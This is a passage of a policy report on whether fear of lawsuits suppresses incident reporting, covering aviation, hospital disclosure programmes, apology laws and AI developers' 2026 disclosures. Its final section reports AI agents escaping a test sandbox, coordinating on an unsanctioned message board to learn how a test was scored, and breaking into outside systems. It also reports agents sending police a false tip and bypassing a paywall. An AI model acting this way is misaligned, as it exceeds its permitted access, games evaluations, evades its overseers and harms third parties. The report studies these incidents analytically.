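Companies may also gain from reporting in ways other than a lower penalty. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that the EPA and state inspectors rewarded facilities for reporting themselves by making later inspections less likely. A company might therefore report a minor violation to win goodwill, or to keep inspectors away from something worse, so an increase in reports under a safe harbour wouldn't necessarily mean that fear had been holding companies back.

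### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of a cyberattack, such as a malicious internet address, if they follow its rules. The Act had a ten-year limit and lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it temporarily that November.

The Act is a poor test of whether liability suppresses incident reports, because most of the information it protects isn't embarrassing to share. A company can share the address of a computer that tried to break in without revealing that the attack succeeded or that its own security was weak. Participation also depends on whether companies get anything useful in return, so a change in it would be hard to attribute to the legal protection.

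The government has increasingly required companies to report actual breaches. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes a series of federal mandates for companies in selected industries to report cybersecurity incidents. This suggests that policymakers did not expect voluntary reporting to be enough, even with some legal protection. The protection may still have had an effect, since fewer companies might have reported without it.

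### Whether protection was ever enough

None of these cases shows that legal protection alone raised reporting. Reporting rose most among Danish air traffic controllers, but their protection came with a legal duty to report, a new list of reportable events and a new team of investigators. American hospitals got a legal privilege but no duty to report, and after more than a decade many still saw using it as extra work or doubted that it would hold up in court.

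The evidence that exposure reduces reporting is somewhat stronger than the evidence that protection increases it. The number of Danish reports halved after the authority had to release them, and Florida hospitals stayed out of a system they thought patients' lawyers might be able to use. It may be easier to frighten people into silence than to reassure them afterwards, because a new protection can change what people do only once they have heard about it and believe in it.

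The clearest changes in reporting also followed changes in exposure to publicity and official punishment. Protection from private lawsuits has changed mainly in health care, where counts of reported incidents are least reliable. Hospital data of this quality could easily fail to show whether a legal privilege has as large an effect as its supporters think or no effect at all.

Aviation may offer a way to measure the effect properly. Radar records how close aircraft come to each other whether or not anyone files a report, so researchers could use it to count losses of separation and work out what share of them controllers reported before and after a change in the law. Denmark adopted mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting in 2001, and Europe required its member states to do so by 2005, so other countries could have served as a comparison group. In hospitals, the same reviewers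 could read random samples of patient records from before and after a new privilege, in states that adopted it and states that did not.

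## What happened to claims when hospitals admitted errors

Fear of lawsuits would be a poor reason for doctors to stay silent about errors if admitting them didn't lead to more or costlier claims. Some American hospitals have tried communication-and-resolution programmes, in which they admit errors to patients, explain them and offer compensation early.

These programmes involve telling patients about errors rather than filing incident reports. But a patient learns far more from a hospital's admission than from a confidential report, so if disclosure doesn't raise the cost of claims, reporting probably doesn't either.

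### How the programmes work

The approach began at a Veterans Affairs hospital in Kentucky and the University of Michigan Health System, and more than 200 hospitals have since started to adopt it, according to Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*. They describe the version that six Massachusetts hospitals used:

1. A clinician, patient or lawyer tells the hospital's risk managers that a patient has been harmed. Staff talk to the patient about it, and the risk managers offer the clinician coaching and support.
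2. The hospital investigates whether medical care caused the harm, whether the harm was severe, and whether the care fell below the accepted standard.
3. If all three are true, the hospital refers the case to its insurer, which carries out its own review. The hospital also refers any case in which the patient has given formal notice of a possible lawsuit.
4. The hospital and insurer meet the patient, who may bring a lawyer. They explain what they found, apologise and, if the case qualifies, offer money without waiting for a claim.
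5. The hospital uses the findings to prevent the same thing from happening again.

When the University of Michigan Health System finds that it made no error, it explains its reasons to the patient and, if necessary, fights the claim in court.

Insurers have to change their habits too. One participant in Massachusetts said it was hard to pay large sums in "a situation where we have no letter from an attorney".

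### The prediction that claims would rise

*Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) modelled how disclosure would affect litigation. The paper concluded that the model did not support forecasts of fewer or cheaper lawsuits, and that the more pressing question was how much litigation might increase.

Claims could rise because so few injured patients make them now. Only 2% to 3% of people hurt by medical error ever seek compensation, even informally, according to a 2019 review by the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom in Jotwell, an online law journal.

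Suppose errors hurt 1,000 patients, and 30 of them would seek compensation if the hospital disclosed nothing. Disclosure can prevent at most 30 claims, but it could prompt new ones from the other 970. If it dissuades half of the 30, the total still rises once 16 of the 970 (1.6%) claim. Even if it dissuades all 30, the total rises once slightly more than 3% of the others claim.

### Fewer lawsuits in Michigan

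Michigan began its programme in July 2001 and had fully combined it with its safety work by February 2003. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares claims before July 2001 with claims after February 2003. The exception is its figures for time to resolution, which cover all claims after July 2001.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
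| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |
| Average liability costs, per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | −59% |

The clearest change was a fall in lawsuits. Claims that never became lawsuits also fell, but chance could explain that drop. The overall fall is more impressive because the totals include claims that the hospital itself started by telling a patient about an error.

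The study had no comparison hospitals, so it can't show that the programme caused the fall. Michigan had passed a law limiting malpractice lawsuits in 1994, and claims were declining across the state from 2000. The hospital's actuaries had predicted a stable rate of claims, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower after the programme began. That suggests the programme helped, but a forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison group would be. One of the researchers also worked in the hospital's risk management department.

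The number of patients who received compensation fell as well, from about 53 a year to 32. If the hospital had told every patient hurt by an error and offered them money, we might expect more payments. Kachalia and colleagues suggested that the hospital may have become safer, that some patients were satisfied with an apology, or that the hospital stopped settling weak claims. They also acknowledged that the fall might raise doubts about whether the hospital disclosed every error. If it didn't, the results don't refute the prediction that routine disclosure would increase claims.

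A later study of digestive-disease care at Michigan found a similar pattern. According to Medical Economics, patients made 38 claims before the programme and 28 after it, although the later period had far more visits. The rate fell by 57%, and the average cost of a claim fell from $167,309 to $81,107. But the study covered only 66 claims, all from the same health system, so it adds little independent evidence.

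### Incident reports at Michigan

Reports to risk management at the Michigan hospital rose almost sixfold, from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. The hospital linked its incident reporting system to its programme, so a report could lead it to tell a patient about an error. If staff had been silent mainly because they were afraid of patients finding out, reporting should have fallen.

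The programme can't have caused the whole rise in reporting, because reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, before it began. The figures also cover any concern that staff raised and don't show what share of incidents staff reported.

Staff may also have had less to fear personally. The hospital generally settled claims in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. Staff may never have been very afraid of lawsuits, or they may have been afraid and then felt safer. The increase in reports fits either explanation, but it does show that a hospital can be open with patients and still receive many more reports from its staff.

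### Comparison hospitals in Massachusetts

Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) followed individual cases in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*. The hospitals reviewed 989 events between 2013 and 2015, and 5% led to claims or lawsuits, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*.

The low rate of claims is less surprising given that 91% of the events did not meet the criteria for compensation. When the hospitals paid, the median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy compares this with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits, but those patients may have had worse injuries. Some of the difference could also come from patients in the hospitals' programmes accepting too little. Critics worry that these programmes take advantage of people who have no lawyer.

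The 2017 study had no comparison hospitals. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at four of the Massachusetts hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had not adopted the programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of the four.

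This is better evidence than Michigan's because a general decline in claims should have affected the comparison hospitals too. The results are also more modest, so candour may not explain all of Michigan's savings. The fear that admitting errors will greatly increase costs looks exaggerated, at least for hospitals like these, but there is much less evidence that it will cut costs by more than half.

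Michelle Mello worked on the 2007 prediction and both Massachusetts studies, so the later findings are hard to dismiss as the work of people who had always expected good results. However, the Massachusetts researchers acknowledged that they were not fully independent of the group promoting the programme. The 2018 study also covered only the first four and a half years, and Engstrom warned that the early benefits of legal reforms tend to shrink over time while some of their costs grow.

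Another study from 2018 covered a health system in Tennessee. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the average number of new claims fell by two-thirds after the system adopted a similar programme, and that an apology alone resolved 43% of cases in which an error had injured a patient. Like the Michigan study, this one compared claims before and after the programme began, so other changes could explain some of the fall.

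### Hospitals that did not follow through

Other hospitals found the programmes much harder to carry out. Mello and colleagues' 2020 paper reports that five New York City hospitals offered compensation in only one in six cases where they judged that substandard care had caused harm. They mostly paid when the error was clear, the harm was serious and the family was already complaining. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* found that the hospitals were much better at handling events that did not involve substandard care.

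In Washington State, six facilities put only 30 events through their programme in 20 months. Just one hospital said it had changed how it compensated patients.

The Massachusetts hospitals had committed leaders, full-time project managers and a good relationship with their insurers. They also worked hard to explain the programme to doctors. The favourable results therefore come from hospitals that wanted the programme to work and had the staff to run it. A reluctant hospital might admit an error, fail to make an offer and face a lawsuit it could have avoided.

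### Laws that keep apologies out of court

Thirty-nine American states have tried to encourage candour more simply, with apology laws that stop patients from using certain statements by a doctor as evidence in a malpractice lawsuit. *Apology laws and malpractice liability* (Fields, Mello and Kachalia, 2020) explains that most of these laws protect only sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened". A minority also protect explanations or admissions of fault, such as telling a patient that the doctor gave the wrong drug.

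McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested whether these laws reduce malpractice risk. A national insurer gave them eight years of claims data covering 90% of the doctors in one unnamed medical specialty. Unlike public data, these records included claims that ended without a payment.

The laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The total number of claims against these other doctors did not fall, but more of the claims became lawsuits.

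The researchers think the difference depends on what patients already know. Someone injured during an operation can usually guess that something went wrong. A patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may blame the illness until the doctor apologises. The patient can't use the apology in court, but can hire a lawyer to look for other evidence.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study measured the effect of the laws rather than how often doctors apologised. The results may also not apply to other specialties.

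*The Failure of “Sorry”* (McMichael, 2019) summarises two earlier studies by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu that were more favourable to apology laws. Paid claims rose by about 15% at first, but the long-run effect was zero or possibly a decrease. Average payments were about $32,000 lower in states with apology laws. Ho and Liu used public data on claims that ended in a payment, so faster settlements could have made claims seem to increase at first. The data left out claims that ended without a payment, which were more than half of all claims.

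McMichael also looked for signs that doctors felt safer under apology laws. Doctors who fear lawsuits may order extra care to protect themselves, so less fear should mean shorter hospital stays. Among 1.6 million stays for heart attacks, stays were up to 5% longer where the laws applied. A long stay can have many causes, but he found no sign that the laws had reassured doctors.

### Why the programmes and the laws had different results

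A communication-and-resolution programme gives an injured patient an explanation and, if the hospital was at fault, an offer of money. An apology law provides neither. A patient who learns of an error from an apology but receives no offer still has medical bills to pay, and may have to sue to recover the money.

Apologies made outside the hospital programmes may also be worse. *Sorry Is Never Enough*, the 2019 study of apology laws, suggests that doctors in the programmes benefited from training on when to apologise and what to say. Holland & Hart's *Doctors, Don’t Expect a Partial ‘Sorry’ to Reduce Liability* quotes the study's warning that an apology limited to sympathy can seem insincere and make a patient angrier.

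*The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021) similarly argues that the laws have probably failed to reduce malpractice rates because most don't protect the disclosure of errors. But if apologies lead to lawsuits by revealing errors, protecting full admissions could produce even more lawsuits. Only five states had laws protecting admissions of fault when McMichael and his colleagues did their research, so it is hard to tell which view is right.

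The two kinds of study also cover different doctors. Apology laws apply to every doctor in a state, including those whose hospitals have no plan for what to do after an apology, while the programmes with good results were at hospitals that had chosen to adopt them.

Legal protection for apologies does not seem necessary for a programme to work. Michigan had no apology law until 2011, several years after the study of its programme ended. Massachusetts had had one since 1986, so the law can't explain why some hospitals' claims improved after they adopted the programme in late 2012. However, no study has separated the effects of the explanation, the money and the training. Kachalia and colleagues cautioned that Michigan's results may not apply to hospitals that disclose errors without offering compensation.

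### Companies with thousands of claimants

A hospital can usually admit an error to one patient without alerting anyone else, but when a company admits that a product is defective, everyone the product has hurt may find out. For example, thousands of people sued after Bayer recalled Baycol.

The hospital figures can illustrate the difference, although product injuries may cost more or less. Suppose a defect has injured 10,000 people, and 3% of them would sue without an admission. If each of those 300 wins $225,000, the company pays $67.5 million. If it admits the defect and settles each claim for $75,000, it saves money only if fewer than 900 people (9%) claim. If 5,000 people claim, it pays $375 million.

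A company has less to lose by admitting something its customers already know. The same reasoning may explain why apology laws made little difference to surgeons. In the General Motors case, families knew that the airbags had not inflated, but not that the ignition switch could be the cause. They would have learned from an admission whom to sue and why. A company whose product injures a few identifiable customers is more like a hospital, and could offer each of them an explanation and compensation.

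Companies may also face larger awards. Patients could sue the University of Michigan itself only in a court without juries, but they could sue individual staff before a jury. Juries awarded punitive damages against General Motors and Meta.

The hospital studies measured claims by patients, so they give little guidance on lawsuits by governments. A patient can accept an apology and a payment and drop the matter, but a state attorney general may still want a penalty to deter other companies, or a court order to change the product, after the company has compensated every victim. Candour can reduce a penalty when an agency has promised leniency, as the EPA has for self-reported violations, but the reduction depends on the agency's policy, not on whether the victims are satisfied.

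## Case record: AI developers' incident disclosures in 2026

In 2018 Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. He expected companies and governments to share their own incident records, but after eight years they have not done so in the way he hoped. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor argues that companies withhold the records because plaintiffs could use them against the companies.

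A company that catalogues an incident has to record what harm its product did and what caused it. Someone suing over an injury has to prove harm, and can demand such records in discovery. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have the most reason not to document them. McGregor thinks the risk is growing. He cites the March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google, which affects roughly 2,000 pending lawsuits; a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide; and a rising number of product-liability suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

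These cases give AI companies reason to worry, but they don't show how that worry affects record-keeping. McGregor, who has consulted researchers and governments on six continents, names no company that avoided writing something down and doesn't estimate how often this happens. Companies may also choose not to contribute to a public database because staff would have to write the entries, competitors could read them, and no law requires it for most incidents.

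McGregor adds that many companies collect similar information under other names, such as user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws. Engineers may call these records bug reports simply because software companies always have. The names could also reflect legal caution, like GM's recommendation to write "issue" instead of "problem". But plaintiffs can demand a bug report as easily as an incident report, so a different label protects a company only if the document also leaves out the harm.

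McGregor recommends that a company's own lawyers turn its incident records into engineering requirements without adding to its liability, and he is working on how to do this. Lawyers in data-breach investigations have sometimes kept findings from technical staff, which suggests that his proposal will be difficult to carry out.

He published his argument on 23 June 2026. If he is right, we should expect a developer whose AI has harmed someone to be slow to describe what happened. OpenAI had to decide what to say about such an incident less than a month later.

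### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, which act with little human direction. OpenAI had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. It had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, calls this the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems not yet available to the public.

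The main public events are listed below. The first two dates come from Arnold and Llerena, and most of the others from Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own agents were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report, acknowledging that agents also compromised parts of its research infrastructure |
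| September | California's attorney general announces an investigation |
| 30 September | The attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 12 November | Four organisations sue OpenAI and four other AI developers |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If so, fear of lawsuits can't explain why OpenAI didn't report the incident before then.

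California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. Missing such signs points to a need for better monitoring, but a company that ignores them may be trying to avoid learning about a problem.

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the break-in five days after Hugging Face spoke publicly about it. That is quick compared with the 30 days that American medical device makers have to report an injury. But Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI could expect its role to come out and had little to gain from silence. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a developer does when nobody else knows about an incident.

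### What OpenAI left out in July

OpenAI's first account was a summary. Arnold and Llerena listed what was still missing, including:

- how hard the sandbox was to escape;
- how long the attack went on before anyone detected it;
- whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before; and
- how quickly it warned those affected.

They did not blame OpenAI, which had published the summary voluntarily. A plaintiff's lawyer would want answers to the same questions, because those answers could help show whether OpenAI was negligent. Legal caution could therefore explain the omissions, but so could an unfinished investigation. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days later.

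In July, Arnold and Llerena described agents that broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its own investigation in August, which complicated that account. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers. A full explanation published in July could easily have got the motive wrong. That risk is a reason for delay unrelated to lawsuits, but it is not a reason to leave out facts that OpenAI already had, such as when it first learned of the attack.

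OpenAI was already facing many lawsuits when it published a detailed report on its own failure in August. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June over the safety of its products. Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides and violent crimes. A company determined to avoid creating new evidence would not have published the August report. But publishing can also be a legal strategy, since it lets a company explain an embarrassing event before its opponents do and show that it has fixed the problem.

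### Eighty incidents and twenty-seven disclosures

The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and broader monitoring of whether AI companies comply with state law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies.

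California's complaint comes closest to measuring a reporting gap at an AI developer. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of the incidents it knew of.

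Nobody outside OpenAI searched for the incidents, so this isn't an under-reporting rate like those for hospitals. Both figures omit any incidents that OpenAI failed to detect. The figures also weight all incidents equally, so an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count as much as the attack on Hugging Face. Both figures come from one side of an undecided lawsuit.

OpenAI may not have published the other incidents because it thought them trivial, was still investigating them, had no legal duty to publish them, or wanted to avoid bad press or more lawsuits. The totals fit all of these reasons equally well. To tell them apart, we would need to know when OpenAI learned of each incident, how serious it was, and who decided not to publish it.

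OpenAI's response to the state's investigation is better evidence of legal caution. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The department says OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. By then OpenAI had finished a technical report on the main incident, so an incomplete internal investigation is a weaker excuse for withholding details of that incident. A company under investigation also has an obvious reason to give the state no more than it must.

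But that reason is fear of the government, and protecting reports from private lawsuits would not remove it. OpenAI may also have worried that detailed accounts would reveal trade secrets or help other attackers, and companies often negotiate with investigators over how much a subpoena covers.

OpenAI disputes the picture of a secretive company. In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, a spokesperson described "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned activity, meaning model behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. OpenAI said it had:

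- published a detailed technical report;
- commissioned and published a separate independent report;
- notified affected organisations; and
- created a framework for identifying and disclosing further cases.

It also said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

If OpenAI told victims about incidents that it kept from the public, it was probably more worried about publicity or regulators than about private lawsuits. The organisations that its agents attacked are the ones most likely to have grounds for such a lawsuit, so a company worried mainly about being sued would be least willing to tell them. Doctors showed a similar pattern when they told patients about errors but did not report them to their hospitals. The notifications are only weak evidence, because a victim may discover the break-in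 anyway and then be angrier about the silence.

### What California is asking for

OpenAI's exposure is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled its users about safety. If a court counted one violation by each entity per misled user, and there were a million such users, the total would be $5 billion.

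California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and obey court orders to stop unlawful practices. An order restricting tests of new models could hurt OpenAI more than the penalties, because the company depends on testing them quickly. OpenAI's lawyers may therefore have good reason for caution even if they think a large fine is unlikely.

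The state mainly accuses OpenAI of unsafe testing and misleading assurances. OpenAI could have faced the same claims even if it had disclosed every incident on the day of discovery. Disclosure might have weakened the allegation that it misled the public, but also given the state more examples of unsafe tests.

### Incidents that came to light later

The attack on Hugging Face led developers and outsiders to look for other cases. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four organisations filed on 12 November, cites press reports that several developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events.

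Such an increase suggests developers were searching old records for incidents they had not recognised at the time, as Becton Dickinson said it did with its device reports. Late detection therefore plausibly explains much of the delay, although fear could be why nobody searched earlier.

#### OpenAI and the Australian health database

According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and other agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. The press reports the Fund cites appeared on 23 September, nine weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

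There is some evidence here that late detection delayed disclosure. The California Department of Justice says that OpenAI and third parties identified the later attacks. Merken and Scarcella also report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that outside researchers found further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI's agents. If outsiders found an incident first, OpenAI may not have reported it earlier because it didn't know about it.

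Once OpenAI knew, it would have needed time to trace what the agent did and contact the Australian government before going public. But a break-in at a government health database is also unusually embarrassing, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny. The date of a news story isn't enough to tell which of these mattered, because it shows when the public learned of the incident, not when OpenAI did.

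#### Anthropic's break-ins and the false police tip

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's.

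OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It may also have made an admission less damaging, because the press already had a more dramatic example. That would suggest concern about reputation more than about lawsuits, as with carmakers that announce recalls soon after a competitor does.

Two more incidents became public in October. A Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Claude had got around a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote count data. The Irreplaceable Education Fund cites news reports from 12 October for the tip and from 25 October for the Georgia data. ABC News cited officials for its account of the tip.

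A false tip could harm an innocent person, which would give a developer's lawyers reason to worry. It would also be hard to detect, because an agent submitting a police form may look to a monitoring system much like an agent submitting any other form, and the police have no simple way to tell that a tip came from an AI. Late detection and uncertainty about whom to tell are at least as plausible explanations as fear of a lawsuit, and the date of the news report is consistent with all three.

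#### Google and Meta

Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. Google's model, Gemini, entered the systems of three companies. Several developers made similar admissions within weeks, and the simplest explanation is that they all began looking for the same problem after July. They may also have expected their own cases to come out eventually, so the admissions don't show that they had no fear of lawsuits.

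### Did the law require a report?

A company may also stay silent because nobody has clearly told it to speak. In the United States, no single federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella explain. More general rules cover some incidents:

- Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
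- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal data.
- The FTC can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, for example by concealing known weaknesses.

None of these disclosure rules clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could decide that a break-in at a much smaller company doesn't matter to its own investors. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but breach laws apply only if the data included the kinds of personal information those laws cover.

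California, New York and Illinois have laws written for AI developers that require them to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face attack against the laws' shared definition of the term. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused no such harm.

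The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer, and every part of the definition has to apply:

| Requirement | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguable. The agents bypassed their restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide it |
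| This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour | Probably. The test was meant to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment, and nobody planned an attack on a real company |
| The incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Doubtful. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

A duty to report is much less likely to apply when it depends on several doubtful requirements. Suppose a lawyer estimates the chances that a court would find three requirements met at 60%, 80% and 30%, and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are met is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 14%. The lawyer could still recommend a report in order to be helpful, but would have a respectable reason not to if the aim was to limit liability.

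The fourth category applies only when a model deceives its developer, so the wording would exclude some of the later incidents even more clearly. A false tip deceives the police, and a model that gets around a paywall may not deceive anyone.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident signals greater danger, until it has investigated. Reporting laws are meant to produce that information, but under these laws the duty to report applies only once the developer already has it. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a report when an event gives the government or the public new information about the risk, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure.

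The definition itself may create a legal deterrent to reporting. To report under the fourth category, a developer in effect has to concede that its model deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe has grown, and a plaintiff could quote that concession against it. Under a broader definition, a company could report an event without characterising it, and the report would do less damage in court, even without special legal protection.

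The states also require little more in a report than the date and a short summary, so OpenAI may have told the public more in its voluntary July statement than the law would have required. The European Union's AI Act requires incident reports too, but McGregor notes that it covers only the most serious cases.

Ambiguity therefore explains well why developers did not file formal reports. It explains less well why they did not tell the public, because a company can publish an incident without any duty to do so, as OpenAI did. Ambiguity and fear can also combine, because a vague definition lets AI developers choose the less damaging label, as GM's engineers did with "customer convenience".

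### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks to its business, which gives outsiders an unusual chance to see what an AI developer fears. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, has more than 90 pages of risk factors.

Anthropic warned that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, raising the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also warned that its models might act outside its intended controls when it uses them internally (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

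These warnings concern incidents rather than their disclosure. The closest to a stated fear of speaking openly is Anthropic's warning that its public position on safety could bring it "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A company that expects to suffer for discussing danger in general could reasonably expect to suffer for publishing examples, but this is an inference. The political risk would also remain if nobody could sue.

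Risk factors are also poor evidence of what a company worries about. Lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one that the company left out. So the filing is an example of liability leading to disclosure, as shareholder lawsuits seem to have done with recalls. But a general warning that models might escape control is less damaging to Anthropic than a description of an incident in which one did.

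Plaintiffs can cite even general warnings in a complaint. On 10 November Anthropic filed an amended version of the document. Two days later the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quoted the passage about insurance in their lawsuit, as evidence that the company knew how dangerous its products were. For the same purpose, they quoted the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta on the dangers of AI, including some remarks more than ten years old. California likewise argues that OpenAI should have foreseen this AI-powered cyberattack because it had warned about such attacks for nearly a decade.

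McGregor is therefore right that plaintiffs will use an AI company's own words about harm. But these were public statements, many of which the companies made to attract investors, staff or political support. The prospect of seeing them in court did not stop the companies from making them.

### Do candid companies attract more scrutiny?

Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that as long as reporting stayed almost entirely voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Their concern applies to regulators and the press as much as to lawsuits. If they are right, a developer could be better off saying nothing even when it has done little wrong.

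OpenAI's case seems to support the prediction. OpenAI published a report, commissioned another, and acknowledged more than 80 incidents to the state, which then used that number against the company. Its spokesperson made a similar point, saying the company had been singled out.

But OpenAI also had the most alarming known incident. Hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI said anything. California would probably have investigated even if OpenAI had published nothing after 21 July. The state also accuses OpenAI of not being candid enough, which makes it less likely that the company's candour drew the state's attention.

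The other cases are mixed. The FTC's subpoena of Anthropic, which had disclosed several break-ins of its own, fits the prediction. But the plaintiffs in the November lawsuit sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together and asked for court orders against all five. A developer could not count on avoiding that lawsuit by disclosing less than its competitors.

A fair test would compare developers that had similar incidents and differed only in how much they disclosed. Nobody can make that comparison from public information, because a developer that hid an incident looks the same as one that never had any. We can see the scrutiny faced by companies that disclosed incidents or were exposed by others, but not what other companies avoided by staying silent.

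Scrutiny did not stop the flow of information. OpenAI published its August report two months after Florida sued it. News of the Australian break-in came in the same month that California announced its investigation, and the Philadelphia and Georgia incidents became public after the state had served its subpoena. Some of this news may have come from officials or researchers, so it doesn't prove that developers remained willing to volunteer incidents. But if the threat of legal action had silenced everyone, there should have been less news of incidents in October.

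Legal pressure may have affected how much detail developers disclosed more than whether they disclosed incidents at all. The California Department of Justice says that OpenAI admitted the number of incidents but would not describe them fully. A count of 80 incidents is much less useful for preventing another escape than a full account of a few.

California's suit could eventually show what caused the delays. In discovery, the state can ask when OpenAI learned of each incident and request the messages in which staff discussed whether to publish it, though privilege may protect some of the lawyers' advice. If the messages show that engineers were still working out what had happened, an unfinished investigation will look like the main cause. If they show that managers held back finished accounts because of possible lawsuits, McGregor will have the evidence his argument lacks.

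## Legal protection for AI incident reports

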